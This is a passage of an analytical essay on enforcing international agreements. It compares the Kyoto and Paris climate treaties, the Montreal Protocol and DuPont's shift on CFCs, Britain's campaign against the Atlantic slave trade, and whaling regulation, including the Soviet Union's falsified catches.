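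The simple version's most serious omission is that states deal with each other repeatedly, which is the usual reason for optimism. If patient states expect to keep dealing with each other indefinitely, they can in theory sustain full cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating if anyone cheats. With two states the threat is believable, since neither would go on restraining itself alone. If one of ten states cheated, the other nine would harm themselves by stopping, so they would be tempted to negotiate a new deal and carry on. Barrett argued that once renegotiation is possible, three or more states may be unable to sustain full cooperation.

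### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol had a threshold for taking effect but no penalty for staying out. It set binding targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community, and these targets averaged five per cent below 1990 emissions over 2008 to 2012, according to the UNFCCC's *Text of the Kyoto Protocol*. China, India and other developing countries could join without having to cut emissions. The protocol would take effect once 55 states had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. It took effect in February 2005.

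This design did not make joining more attractive as membership grew. Joining could even become less attractive, because factories that use a lot of energy could move to countries without limits, a problem economists call leakage. In 2001 President George W. Bush's administration announced that the United States would not ratify. The Senate's objections already made approval unlikely, and the country would share in any benefit from other countries' cuts without ratifying.

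The American refusal also weakened the treaty for the countries that stayed. Barrett says that Canada and Japan, worried about leakage, would ratify only with generous credit for the carbon absorbed by their forests and land. The remaining countries had leverage because, without the United States, Russia had to join for the protocol to reach the 55 per cent threshold. Russia had little reason to refuse, since its emissions in 2005 were almost 29 per cent below its limit, which left it with surplus permits to sell. A country over its own limit could buy these permits and comply without any fall in global emissions.

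Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level. By 2005 they were about 25 per cent above it, excluding forests and land use. The government that ratified the protocol had not adopted the policies needed to meet the target, and the next government gave up on meeting it. Canada announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Barrett had argued in 1999 that compliance becomes "a moot issue" if a treaty cannot deter states from leaving.

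Canada would have been little worse off if it had stayed in the Kyoto Protocol and missed its target. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in the first period had to make up 130 tonnes in the next. But each country had to agree to its own limit for that next period, so it could insist on a limit loose enough to absorb the penalty, or miss the target again. The penalty was not legally binding, because that required an amendment. Saudi Arabia proposed one, which was on the agenda of the United Nations' *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), but the parties had not adopted any by 2008. The parties could also suspend an offender's right to trade permits. But if the offender was a large seller, this would raise the price for every country that needed to buy, so some compliant members would have opposed it.

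In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled them illegal. The European Union prepared tariffs in response on products including citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state in presidential elections. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, before the European ones took effect. As the injured party, the European Union had a reason to carry out its threat, and it could aim the tariffs at the United States alone. By contrast, countries cannot withhold a cooler climate from a single country.

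Adding trade penalties to Kyoto would have been difficult, because making almost any product releases greenhouse gases. To tax imports fairly, customs officials would need to know the emissions from making each one, which can differ greatly even between identical goods from the same country. A tariff on everything from non-members would be simpler but more likely to start a trade war, especially if the targeted countries thought the treaty unfair. Barrett preferred separate agreements for particular gases and industries, each enforced in whatever way suited it.

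Unlike Kyoto, the Paris Agreement of 2015 let each state choose its own target rather than accept a limit set by others, so developing countries made pledges too. Binding targets would almost certainly have needed the US Senate's approval. An early draft included options on trade measures, but Barrett and Dannenberg note that the final agreement made no link to trade. Far more countries joined than Kyoto had bound because the agreement mostly did not require them to do more than they chose to.

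The Paris Agreement relies on regular reviews to push states toward stronger pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg also tested this approach, in a game that Inside Climate News described in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Players set a common goal, pledged contributions to a pot, and had to collect enough to avert a catastrophe without knowing exactly how much they needed. Reviewing the pledges led players to set higher targets and pledge more, but Barrett (2016) reported that they did not contribute more.

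Leaving the Paris Agreement is also easy. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would withdraw, though the withdrawal could not take effect until November 2020. The country rejoined in 2021 under President Biden, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025.

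## The ozone treaty: how producers came to accept a ban

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, agreed in September 1987, has the trade penalty that Kyoto and Paris lack. Every member of the United Nations has joined it. Global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by over 95 per cent by the time *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) compared the Montreal and Kyoto protocols. The companies that made these chemicals fought regulation for more than a decade before accepting a ban.

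The most important of the chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. General Motors' laboratories discovered them in the 1920s, and the chemical company DuPont sold them as Freon. They do not burn and are barely toxic, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and spray cans.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone shields the ground from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. According to a 1971 estimate, losing 1 per cent of the ozone would cause 7,000 extra cases a year.

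### Fifteen years of resistance and retreat

DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements and before Congress to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. It also asked for a delay of two or three years while scientists tested the theory. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), the company warned that industries tied to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper, quotes a July 1975 trade magazine in which the company's chairman called the theory "a science fiction tale".

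Consumers acted before the government did. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, other companies followed, and American demand for aerosols fell by more than half. Sunstein attributes the drop to how easily people could picture skin cancer and give up spray cans. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in nonessential aerosols.

European governments refused to adopt a similar ban. Britain earned foreign currency from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers. European companies went on selling CFCs for spray cans, and Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost 20 per cent of the world market because of the one-sided ban. DuPont now had a reason to want any further rule to bind its foreign competitors too.

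In 1980 the EPA proposed extending the limits to other uses, and DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against them. The threat of wider limits soon passed, because Ronald Reagan's administration disliked new regulation and the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of ozone loss from 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent.

DuPont then stopped funding its research on substitutes. Its chemists had identified several candidates by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that these substitutes "could never hope to compete" with CFCs on price. In the early 1980s the lack of a rule kept companies from developing substitutes, although people often credit substitutes with making the ozone treaty possible.

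It is unclear how much research DuPont abandoned. Smith (1998), who studied the ethics of the company's strategy, records spending of $3 million to $4 million a year in the 1970s and none in the early 1980s. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives about $70 million for the second half of the 1970s.

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. No model had predicted this "hole", and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs had caused it.

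In June 1986, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence and found that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. Management accepted their advice to support a cap at existing levels. The Alliance announced its support for international limits that September, and DuPont followed. In its statement, DuPont still maintained that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over the previous 20 years, but Joseph Glas, the head of its Freon division, offered to share the company's assessment of workable substitutes with the EPA. Opponents of a phase-out lost their best argument once the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years.

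The United States initially sought cuts of 95 per cent, and the European Community offered a freeze. They settled on 50 per cent. DuPont had wanted a slower transition but supported the treaty.

In February 1988 three senators reminded DuPont of its old pledge. Heckert replied on 4 March that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Within two weeks an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen by up to 3 per cent over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop producing CFCs altogether (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*). The head of the EPA did not call for a complete phase-out until September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

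DuPont's announcement set no date, and Smith notes that the company was still making CFCs in 1995. DuPont said the American government had asked it to continue because owners of existing equipment still needed CFCs.

### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont said it followed the science. Its reversal in March 1988 fits that explanation well, since it came within days of the panel's report. Its decision in 1986 to accept international limits fits less well, because the cause of the Antarctic hole was still in dispute. Scientists did not have strong evidence linking chlorine to the hole until aircraft took measurements in the autumn of 1987. Maxwell and Briscoe regard 1986 as the turning point and think the events of 1988 sped up the change.

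Fear of rules that applied only in the United States better explains what happened in 1986. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to regulate CFCs, and under the settlement the agency had to propose a decision by May 1987. EPA officials said publicly that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and the Alliance's director believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont had already lost business to European companies under the aerosol ban, and it supported the treaty only after American officials assured it that the text would give those companies no advantage. Neither Maxwell and Briscoe nor Smith reports that the company feared damages claims from people with skin cancer.

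DuPont could also afford to lose CFCs. Smith puts its CFC sales at $600 million a year, only 2 per cent of the company's total, although DuPont held half of the American market and about a quarter of the world's. After-tax operating income was 1.6 per cent of sales in the late 1970s and 3 per cent in the early 1980s. The patents had expired long before, and the industry had too many plants.

Producers could expect better margins on substitutes than on CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the most common CFCs, in smaller quantities and with few competitors able to make them. Customers could afford the higher prices because the coolant was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. In 1988 the market at stake was worth $2.7 billion a year (Los Angeles Times, *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*). The Los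 Angeles Times (1990) reported that by 1990 DuPont had spent more than $100 million on research and expected to spend up to $1 billion on the transition.

A limit on CFCs could also make the remaining CFCs more valuable. The EPA projected that shortages under the treaty would bring the five American producers about $7 billion in profit, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. Congress later taxed away part of this windfall.

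The prospect of profit alone cannot explain the change, because DuPont had known about the substitutes since the 1970s and had shelved them. It needed governments to remove the cheaper CFCs from the market first. By 1986 it expected them to do so, and a worldwide rule would create a worldwide market for the substitutes. DuPont then became what Yandle calls a "bootlegger", a business that supports a regulation for profit while "Baptists", in this case environmentalists, support it on principle. The most likely explanation is that scientific findings and public alarm made regulation probable, the aerosol ban had taught DuPont to prefer a treaty to a national rule, and substitutes made the treaty tolerable and perhaps lucrative.

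DuPont got only part of what it had hoped for. Electronics companies, which had bought its most profitable CFC as a cleaning solvent, switched to water-based cleaning or found ways to do without cleaning. Congress also restricted some of the new substitutes in 1990.

### Why the American government wanted a treaty

Sunstein focuses more on the government than on the company. He argues that the United States pushed for the ozone treaty because it expected to gain far more than it would pay, even if no other country acted. The table gives the EPA's estimates at the time, as he reports them, with money in billions of 1985 dollars.

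| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Ozone lost by 2050 | Ozone lost by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
| US makes the cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 10.4% | 49% |
| Treaty | 3,575 | 21 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

In the last section's ten-state example, a state that stopped alone was worse off. The United States, by contrast, would have gained about 65 times its cost by acting alone on ozone, so it had no reason to free-ride. It still had a strong reason to want a treaty, because growing production elsewhere would have replaced what it gave up, and by 2100 its own cuts would have saved almost no ozone.

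The benefits come mostly from avoided deaths. The EPA projected over five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and 200,000 with a 50 per cent cut in CFCs. Such long-range estimates are uncertain, and the EPA may have overstated the benefits because it wanted the rule. But even if its estimate was ten times too high, the benefits of acting alone would still have been more than six times the costs. President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers also found that the benefits far outweighed the costs, which helped the EPA defeat the budget officials who opposed deep cuts.

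Sunstein used estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it about $12 billion in benefits. He did not endorse the figures, and argued only that officials of both parties believed the treaty was a bad bargain. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that the comparison understates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how many more kinds of measures are needed to address it.

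National costs and benefits explain Europe's behaviour less well. Britons also faced a risk of skin cancer, yet Britain opposed deep cuts for years. It changed its position once ICI saw the commercial opportunity in substitutes. The American cost estimate of $21 billion also depended on the industry, because it was plausible only if companies could replace CFCs cheaply.

### How the treaty works

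The original terms were modest. Industrialised members had to freeze CFC production at its 1986 level by 1989 and halve it by 1998, according to a summary from the Clinton White House. Halons, used to put out fires, faced only a freeze. DuPont itself estimated in 1988 that ozone destruction would still more than double over the next century under these terms. In London in 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

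They could tighten the limits this fast because the treaty lets members speed up the schedule for a chemical already on the list, through a procedure called adjustment. Members first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the new schedule, and since 1990 that majority has had to include most of the developing members voting and most of the industrialised ones. The schedule then binds every member six months later, with no further ratification. By joining, a state therefore agrees in advance to be bound by stricter limits even if it votes against them. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years, which gives members regular occasions to tighten the rules.

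The trade measures prohibit members from trading CFCs with states outside the treaty. They also cover products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. The negotiators considered banning trade in goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, but the members later decided this was impractical. Customs officers can check what a refrigerator contains, so the treaty avoided the practical problem that tariffs under Kyoto would have faced. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992, and many accounts credit the trade measures.

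The treaty entered into force in January 1989, after at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Poorer countries were harder to persuade. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90 per cent of its CFCs. The treaty gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person ten extra years to comply. But China and India, where consumption was growing quickly, stayed out until the richer members also agreed to pay.

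The treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund in London in 1990. It began with $160 million for three years, plus another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The Fund covers the extra costs of complying with the treaty, such as converting a refrigerator factory or compensating the owner of a CFC plant for closing it. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million to shut down its CFC production in stages. Seven industrialised and seven developing countries run the Fund together, so the donors cannot set the terms alone. The members agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

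Companies also considerably influenced how the treaty developed. Falkner argues that governments depended on them to know what was feasible, since no government seriously considered searching for substitutes itself. Thirteen producers pooled their toxicity testing while competing to sell the substitutes. DuPont invested in both HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone than CFCs, and HFCs, which do none, while ICI concentrated on HFCs. The American and European positions then split along the same lines, and by the early 1990s most European governments wanted to end HCFCs earlier than the United States did.

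The treaty worked less smoothly where users found the substitutes unattractive. Industrialised members were supposed to give up methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to kill soil pests, by 2005. American strawberry and tomato growers insisted they had no adequate replacement. The United States obtained exemptions for 2005 equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, and kept requesting them for soil use for another decade.

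### Smuggling and the missing CFC-11

When industrialised countries stopped making CFCs at the end of 1995, millions of American cars still had air conditioners that ran on them. Developing countries could legally produce CFCs until 2010, and Russia had missed its deadline to stop. CFCs were cheaper there, which made smuggling profitable. Traders labelled new CFCs as recycled ones, which were legal to import, or diverted cargoes declared as in transit to other countries. Estimates for the mid-1990s put the illegal flow into the United States at 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year, and customs officials in Miami ranked CFCs second only to drugs among smuggled goods by value.

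American prosecutors brought cases against the smugglers, and in 1997 the treaty's members agreed to require licences for imports and exports. To limit the supply, they also restricted exports from Russia, which had told them in 1995 that it could not comply on time, and supported international funding for its transition. Donors then paid to close Russia's plants, which stopped production in 2000. Smuggling declined as the old equipment wore out and the remaining sources of CFCs closed.

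A more serious breach came to light in 2018. The concentration of CFC-11, once a common ingredient in insulating foam, should have been falling steadily in the air, since countries had reported almost no production for years. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, and concluded that someone was probably making the chemical again.

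The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group based in London, then approached foam companies in China. Eighteen companies in ten provinces told it that they used CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of the rise came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, and nobody has established where the rest came from.

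China's government inspected more than a thousand companies, closed illegal production sites and prosecuted offenders. By 2019, emissions both from eastern China and worldwide had returned to roughly their level before the increase, according to two studies published in 2021.

The treaty's reporting system had missed the cheating because it relies on figures from governments, and illegal plants do not appear in them. Atmospheric scientists detected it because CFC-11 has no natural source and stays in the air for decades. They could locate it because two monitoring stations happened to be downwind, but much of the world has no comparable coverage. After the source was located, China would have gained little by protecting a few small foam companies, and would have lost standing in a treaty that had paid for its transition away from CFCs.

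### The Kigali Amendment and the recovery of ozone

HFCs solved the ozone problem but are powerful greenhouse gases, many of them thousands of times stronger than carbon dioxide by weight. After seven years of negotiation, the members agreed in Kigali in October 2016 to phase them down as well. Industrialised countries are to cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036. China, Brazil and South Africa have until 2045 to complete their cuts, and India and several oil-producing states until 2047. The amendment took effect in January 2019, and 160 states and the European Union had ratified it by October 2024. Full compliance could avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100.

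American chemical companies had newer refrigerants to sell and supported the Kigali Amendment. The Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. Unlike the Kyoto Protocol, the amendment also set limits for developing countries.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs released decades ago are still in the air. The treaty's scientific panel estimated in its 2022 assessment that, if countries keep their current policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

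## Enforcement by a dominant state: the slave trade and whaling

The ozone treaty gave chemical companies something else to sell and gave poorer countries money to comply. Britain had much less to offer the states it wanted to bring into its campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, and it relied more on its navy. The slave trade was a trade in human beings rather than a technology, but it belongs among these cases because it is a severe test of whether rules can overcome commercial interests. In the 1980s the United States put milder pressure on the last whaling nations by threatening their access to American fish and markets.

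### Britain bans its own slave trade

British ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. British colonies, which depended on slave labour, produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were still rising when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that slavery was already in decline and that abolition suited British capitalism, but the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), consider that view discredited.

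Planters, slave traders and shippers had much to lose, and by Olson's reasoning they should have been easier to organise than the public. But Olson made an exception for religious movements, and Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England, supplied nearly all the money and organisation for abolition. In 1791 and 1792 the campaign sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost a fifth of the country's adult men. The planters had only 20 to 36 firm votes in the House of Commons and needed conservative support. The French Revolution made conservatives afraid of all reform, which delayed abolition for more than a decade. By 1807, however, many conservatives found it easier to give up the slave trade than to extend the vote or grant Catholics equal rights.

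### Treaties, payments and patrols

Britain could not ban other countries' slave trades. Its navy could seize enemy ships during the war against Napoleon, but in 1817 a British judge ruled that it had no right to search foreign ships in peacetime without a treaty. Britain therefore needed every seafaring nation's consent to search its ships.

Britain paid for some of that consent. Portugal agreed in 1815 to stop trading in slaves north of the equator. In return, Britain gave it £300,000 for ships the navy had seized and cancelled the rest of a £600,000 loan. Spain received £400,000 under a treaty of 1817 and promised to end its trade completely in 1820, but its colony of Cuba went on importing slaves until 1867.

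Under treaties of 1817 and 1818, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands let British warships search their merchant ships, and gained the same right over British ones. A captured ship went before a mixed court, with a judge from each country. The mixed courts made the arrangement easier for a proud government to accept but made the results less predictable. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, a 2012 article on the campaign, notes that an acquittal could depend on which country's judge decided the case.

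The treaties had large gaps. At first the navy could not get a ship condemned if it was plainly fitted out for slaves but had none on board. Portugal allowed searches only north of the equator. A slave trader could also change flags, so one country outside the system could shelter traders from all the others. The United States had banned slave imports in 1808 but refused to let Britain search ships under its flag until 1862. France allowed searches in 1831, then suspended the agreement in 1845 because the public resented the searches.

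The trade continued on an enormous scale. Kaufmann and Pape report that an average of 525,000 people a decade crossed the Atlantic as slaves from 1811 to 1850, compared with 771,000 in the 1790s. In the late 1840s, thirty years after the first search treaties, West Africa was exporting more than 78,000 people a year, close to the peak of the 1780s. Britain had contributed to this in 1846, when it stopped taxing foreign sugar more heavily than sugar from its own colonies. Brazil and Cuba then sold more sugar, which increased their demand for slaves.

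Britain responded by increasing its patrols off West Africa from fewer than ten ships before 1835 to about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people over the whole campaign. Slave traders shipped over two million people between 1811 and 1850 alone. The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, whose research the article summarises, found that the patrols reduced the trade modestly at best.

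### The coercion of Brazil

Brazil agreed in 1826 to outlaw the slave trade, as a condition of British recognition of its independence. It passed a law in 1831 but did not enforce it, and the trade grew.

Britain had already tried force without a treaty. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships, and by 1842 Portugal had accepted a stronger agreement. But British law also restrained the navy. In 1840 Captain Joseph Denman raided a slave-trading station at Gallinas in West Africa, freed about 800 people and destroyed the traders' stores. One trader sued him for damages. Denman won, but the case took six years and discouraged other officers from similar raids.

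In 1845 Brazil closed the mixed court at Rio de Janeiro, according to Sullivan's *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*. Parliament then authorised the seizure of Brazilian slave ships and their trial in British courts, relying on a clause in the 1826 treaty that classed slave trading as piracy. The government's own lawyers came to doubt that this was legal. Still, although the treaty had failed to stop the trade, it gave Britain an argument for using force.

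The campaign nearly lost its support at home in 1850, when the House of Commons voted on a motion to end the African patrols and the treaties behind them. The motion failed by 232 to 154, after the prime minister and the foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, threatened to resign. By June British warships were entering Brazilian harbours, and one exchanged fire with a fort at Paranaguá. On 11 July Brazil's Council of State concluded that a long conflict would paralyse commerce, might encourage slaves to revolt, and would leave the country exposed in a war it expected with Argentina. Brazil passed a new law against the slave trade in September, and the trade had virtually ended by 1853.

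*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* objects to accounts that credit this result to the navy alone. Brazil was too violent and divided in the 1830s to enforce a ban that its richest citizens opposed. By 1850 it had a stronger central government, and planters had grown resentful of the Portuguese slave traders to whom they owed money. Britain could not patrol Brazil's coast forever, so only Brazil could keep the trade closed. But the government that ended the trade had close ties to the planters and had publicly defended slavery, so it probably would not have acted in 1850 without the warships.

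### What the campaign cost, and why Britain paid

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain an average of 1.78 per cent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
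| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Diplomatic, legal and naval costs | 0.05% |

The items add up to 1.95 per cent, so the published total appears to leave out the exports to West Africa. Ships, courts and diplomats cost only 0.05 per cent. Most of the estimate is business that Britain might have done if it had kept trading in slaves and using their labour, which is much harder to measure than a naval budget. The true figure could be well below 1.78 per cent, but the sacrifice would still be unusual. Rich countries, by comparison, gave an average of 0.23 per cent of national income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

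Kaufmann and Pape also count about 5,000 British deaths, mostly from disease. Their figure includes deaths among soldiers and officials and on expeditions inland. History Reclaimed, a British history website, counts more than 2,000 casualties among the warships' crews.

Kaufmann and Pape explain Britain's persistence mainly by its elections. After the vote was extended in 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate. The two main parties were only 4 to 16 per cent of the vote apart in the elections from 1835 to 1857, so neither could safely offend Dissenters. In 1841 the Whig government proposed making slave-grown foreign sugar cheaper. Thirty-three of its members deserted it over the issue, and it fell. Dissenters accepted the cost because they saw slavery as one of several corruptions for which God would punish England. Kaufmann and Pape call the resulting bargain between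 a ruling party and a committed moral minority a "saintly logroll".

Other scholars give more weight to conviction and diplomacy. Gwee and Tan studied Parliament's votes on ending the patrols and found that principled opposition to the slave trade explained most of the support for keeping them. That suggests many members were not just calculating, although their own principles are difficult to separate from those of their voters. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) emphasises the decades of treaty-making, which produced a growing international consensus against slavery from the mid-1840s. Kaufmann and Pape, by contrast, found that foreign campaigners had little useful influence in Britain. The two findings are compatible, since international opinion may have mattered more to the countries Britain was pressing. In 1850 Brazil's foreign minister told its legislators that the rest of the civilised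 world opposed the trade, and asked whether Brazil could "resist the torrent".

### Whaling quotas that followed the industry

Fifteen countries signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946. It created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which was supposed to conserve whales so that the industry could continue. *Too Much Is Never Enough*, a 2014 history of Soviet whaling by Ivashchenko and Clapham, describes how the members repeatedly put the industry's immediate income ahead of its future.

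The IWC set one limit for the whole Antarctic catch, measured in "blue whale units". One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, based roughly on how much oil each species yielded. Fleets could count any of these species toward the limit, however rare. The convention also prohibited dividing the limit among countries, so fleets raced to catch as much as possible before the season closed.

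In 1954 the IWC's scientists recommended a limit of 14,500 units, but the members refused to cut the existing limit of 15,500 by even 500. Companies had invested heavily in factory ships and wanted to keep them working. The Dutch delegation used uncertainties in the population estimates to justify delay, and in 1958 it proposed raising the limit to 16,000. Norway and the Netherlands then left the convention for a time during a quarrel over national shares. With each country setting its own limit, the 1959–60 catch came to 15,512 units.

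A member could also exempt itself from any decision by objecting within 90 days. Unlike members of the ozone treaty, whaling countries could be outvoted on a stricter limit and still not be bound by it. The IWC made deep cuts only after the whales had become scarce, lowering the limit to 9,000 units for 1963–64 and 4,500 for 1965–66.

### The Soviet catches

The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ignored it for about thirty years. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that it killed 534,119 whales in all and left 178,726 of them out of its reports. The table gives the Antarctic catch from 1946 to 1986 for some of the species.

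| Species | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Blue, including pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species | 185,768 | 338,336 |

Fin whales were legal to catch, and the Soviet Union reported more of them than it killed, perhaps to account for the oil and meat from protected species.

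Central planning drove the cheating more than profit did. Moscow set production targets without regard to how many whales were left, and paid crews bonuses of 25 to 60 per cent of their salaries for meeting the targets. A good catch one year often became the next year's target. In 1966, inspectors on one fleet recorded that it had caught 73 per cent of its whales in breach of the rules and had still missed its target.

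Other countries suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. Humpbacks off Australia and New Zealand became so scarce in the early 1960s that whaling stations there closed, and the IWC's scientists doubted the Soviet statistics. But the convention had no procedure for reporting another member's violations, and Norway feared that an open accusation would make the Soviet Union leave.

Norway had proposed international observers in the mid-1950s. The Soviet Union helped delay them until 1972 because they would have curtailed its illegal whaling. According to a secret Soviet report from the early 1960s, 60 per cent of the whales its Antarctic fleets killed were taken illegally, and the fleets would have to stop taking them if observers came aboard.

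The observers reduced the fraud but did not end it. Japanese observers sailed on Soviet ships and Soviet observers on Japanese ones, while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. Some Japanese observers knew of illegal catches and kept quiet. Crews distracted others for the half hour it took to cut up a forbidden whale, according to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*. Japan had falsified records too. *Study suggests Japan falsified catch lengths of sperm whales* (2016) reports that its fleets recorded far fewer large females once observers made cheating harder, a sign that they had been exaggerating the lengths of undersized whales.

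The full extent of the Soviet fraud became public only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when the Russian scientist Alexei Yablokov revealed it in 1993. Some Soviet biologists had kept secret catch records, which let researchers replace most of the false figures for the Southern Hemisphere. Ivashchenko later found the North Pacific figures in the state archives at Vladivostok, according to Clapham's account in the Vashon Beachcomber, a local American newspaper.

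### The moratorium and American pressure

Many countries that did not hunt whales joined the IWC in the 1970s and early 1980s, and in 1982 its members voted 25 to 7 for a moratorium on commercial whaling. The moratorium took effect from the 1985–86 season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, so it did not legally bind them, though Peru soon withdrew its objection.

The United States could use two laws against them. The Pelly Amendment of 1971 allowed the president to ban fish imports from a country that undermined an international conservation agreement. The Packwood–Magnuson Amendment of 1979 required the government to cut an offender's fishing allocation in American waters by at least half. The United States had closed its last whaling station in 1971, so unlike Britain with the slave trade, it had no industry of its own left to sacrifice. Its leverage resembled the trade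 penalties in the ten-state example, except that one country made the threat. A dominant state can also use such threats against a treaty, as the United States did in 2025 when it threatened supporters of a climate rule for shipping.

Japan's fishing in American waters was worth far more than its whaling. In 1984 it agreed to stop commercial whaling by 1988, and the United States agreed not to impose the penalty. Conservation groups sued to force the government to impose it, but the Supreme Court ruled against them five to four in 1986. Japan then withdrew its objection to the moratorium. The United States halved the Soviet fishing allocation in 1985, and Soviet whaling ended in 1987. Ivashchenko and Clapham attribute the end of Soviet whaling to the moratorium and the high cost of running the one remaining fleet.

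The threat to cut Japan's fishing allocation soon lost its force, because American boats were taking over the fishing grounds that foreign fleets had used. By 1988 there was almost no Japanese allocation left to cut. The United States could still have banned imports, but it never did so over whaling. When Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under its objection to the moratorium, President Clinton declined to impose sanctions.

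Japan had meanwhile found another legal route in Article VIII of the convention, which lets a government issue permits to kill whales for scientific research, outside any quota. Japan began using it in the Antarctic in 1987 and sold the meat. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research, and Japan started a new one the following year. In 2018 the IWC rejected a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. Japan left in June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, but gave up its hunt in the Antarctic.

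### The ban, the missing whales and the lost customers

In the early 1960s the whaling industry reported killing more than 60,000 whales a year. In 2023 Norway killed 507 whales commercially, Japan 294 and Iceland 24.

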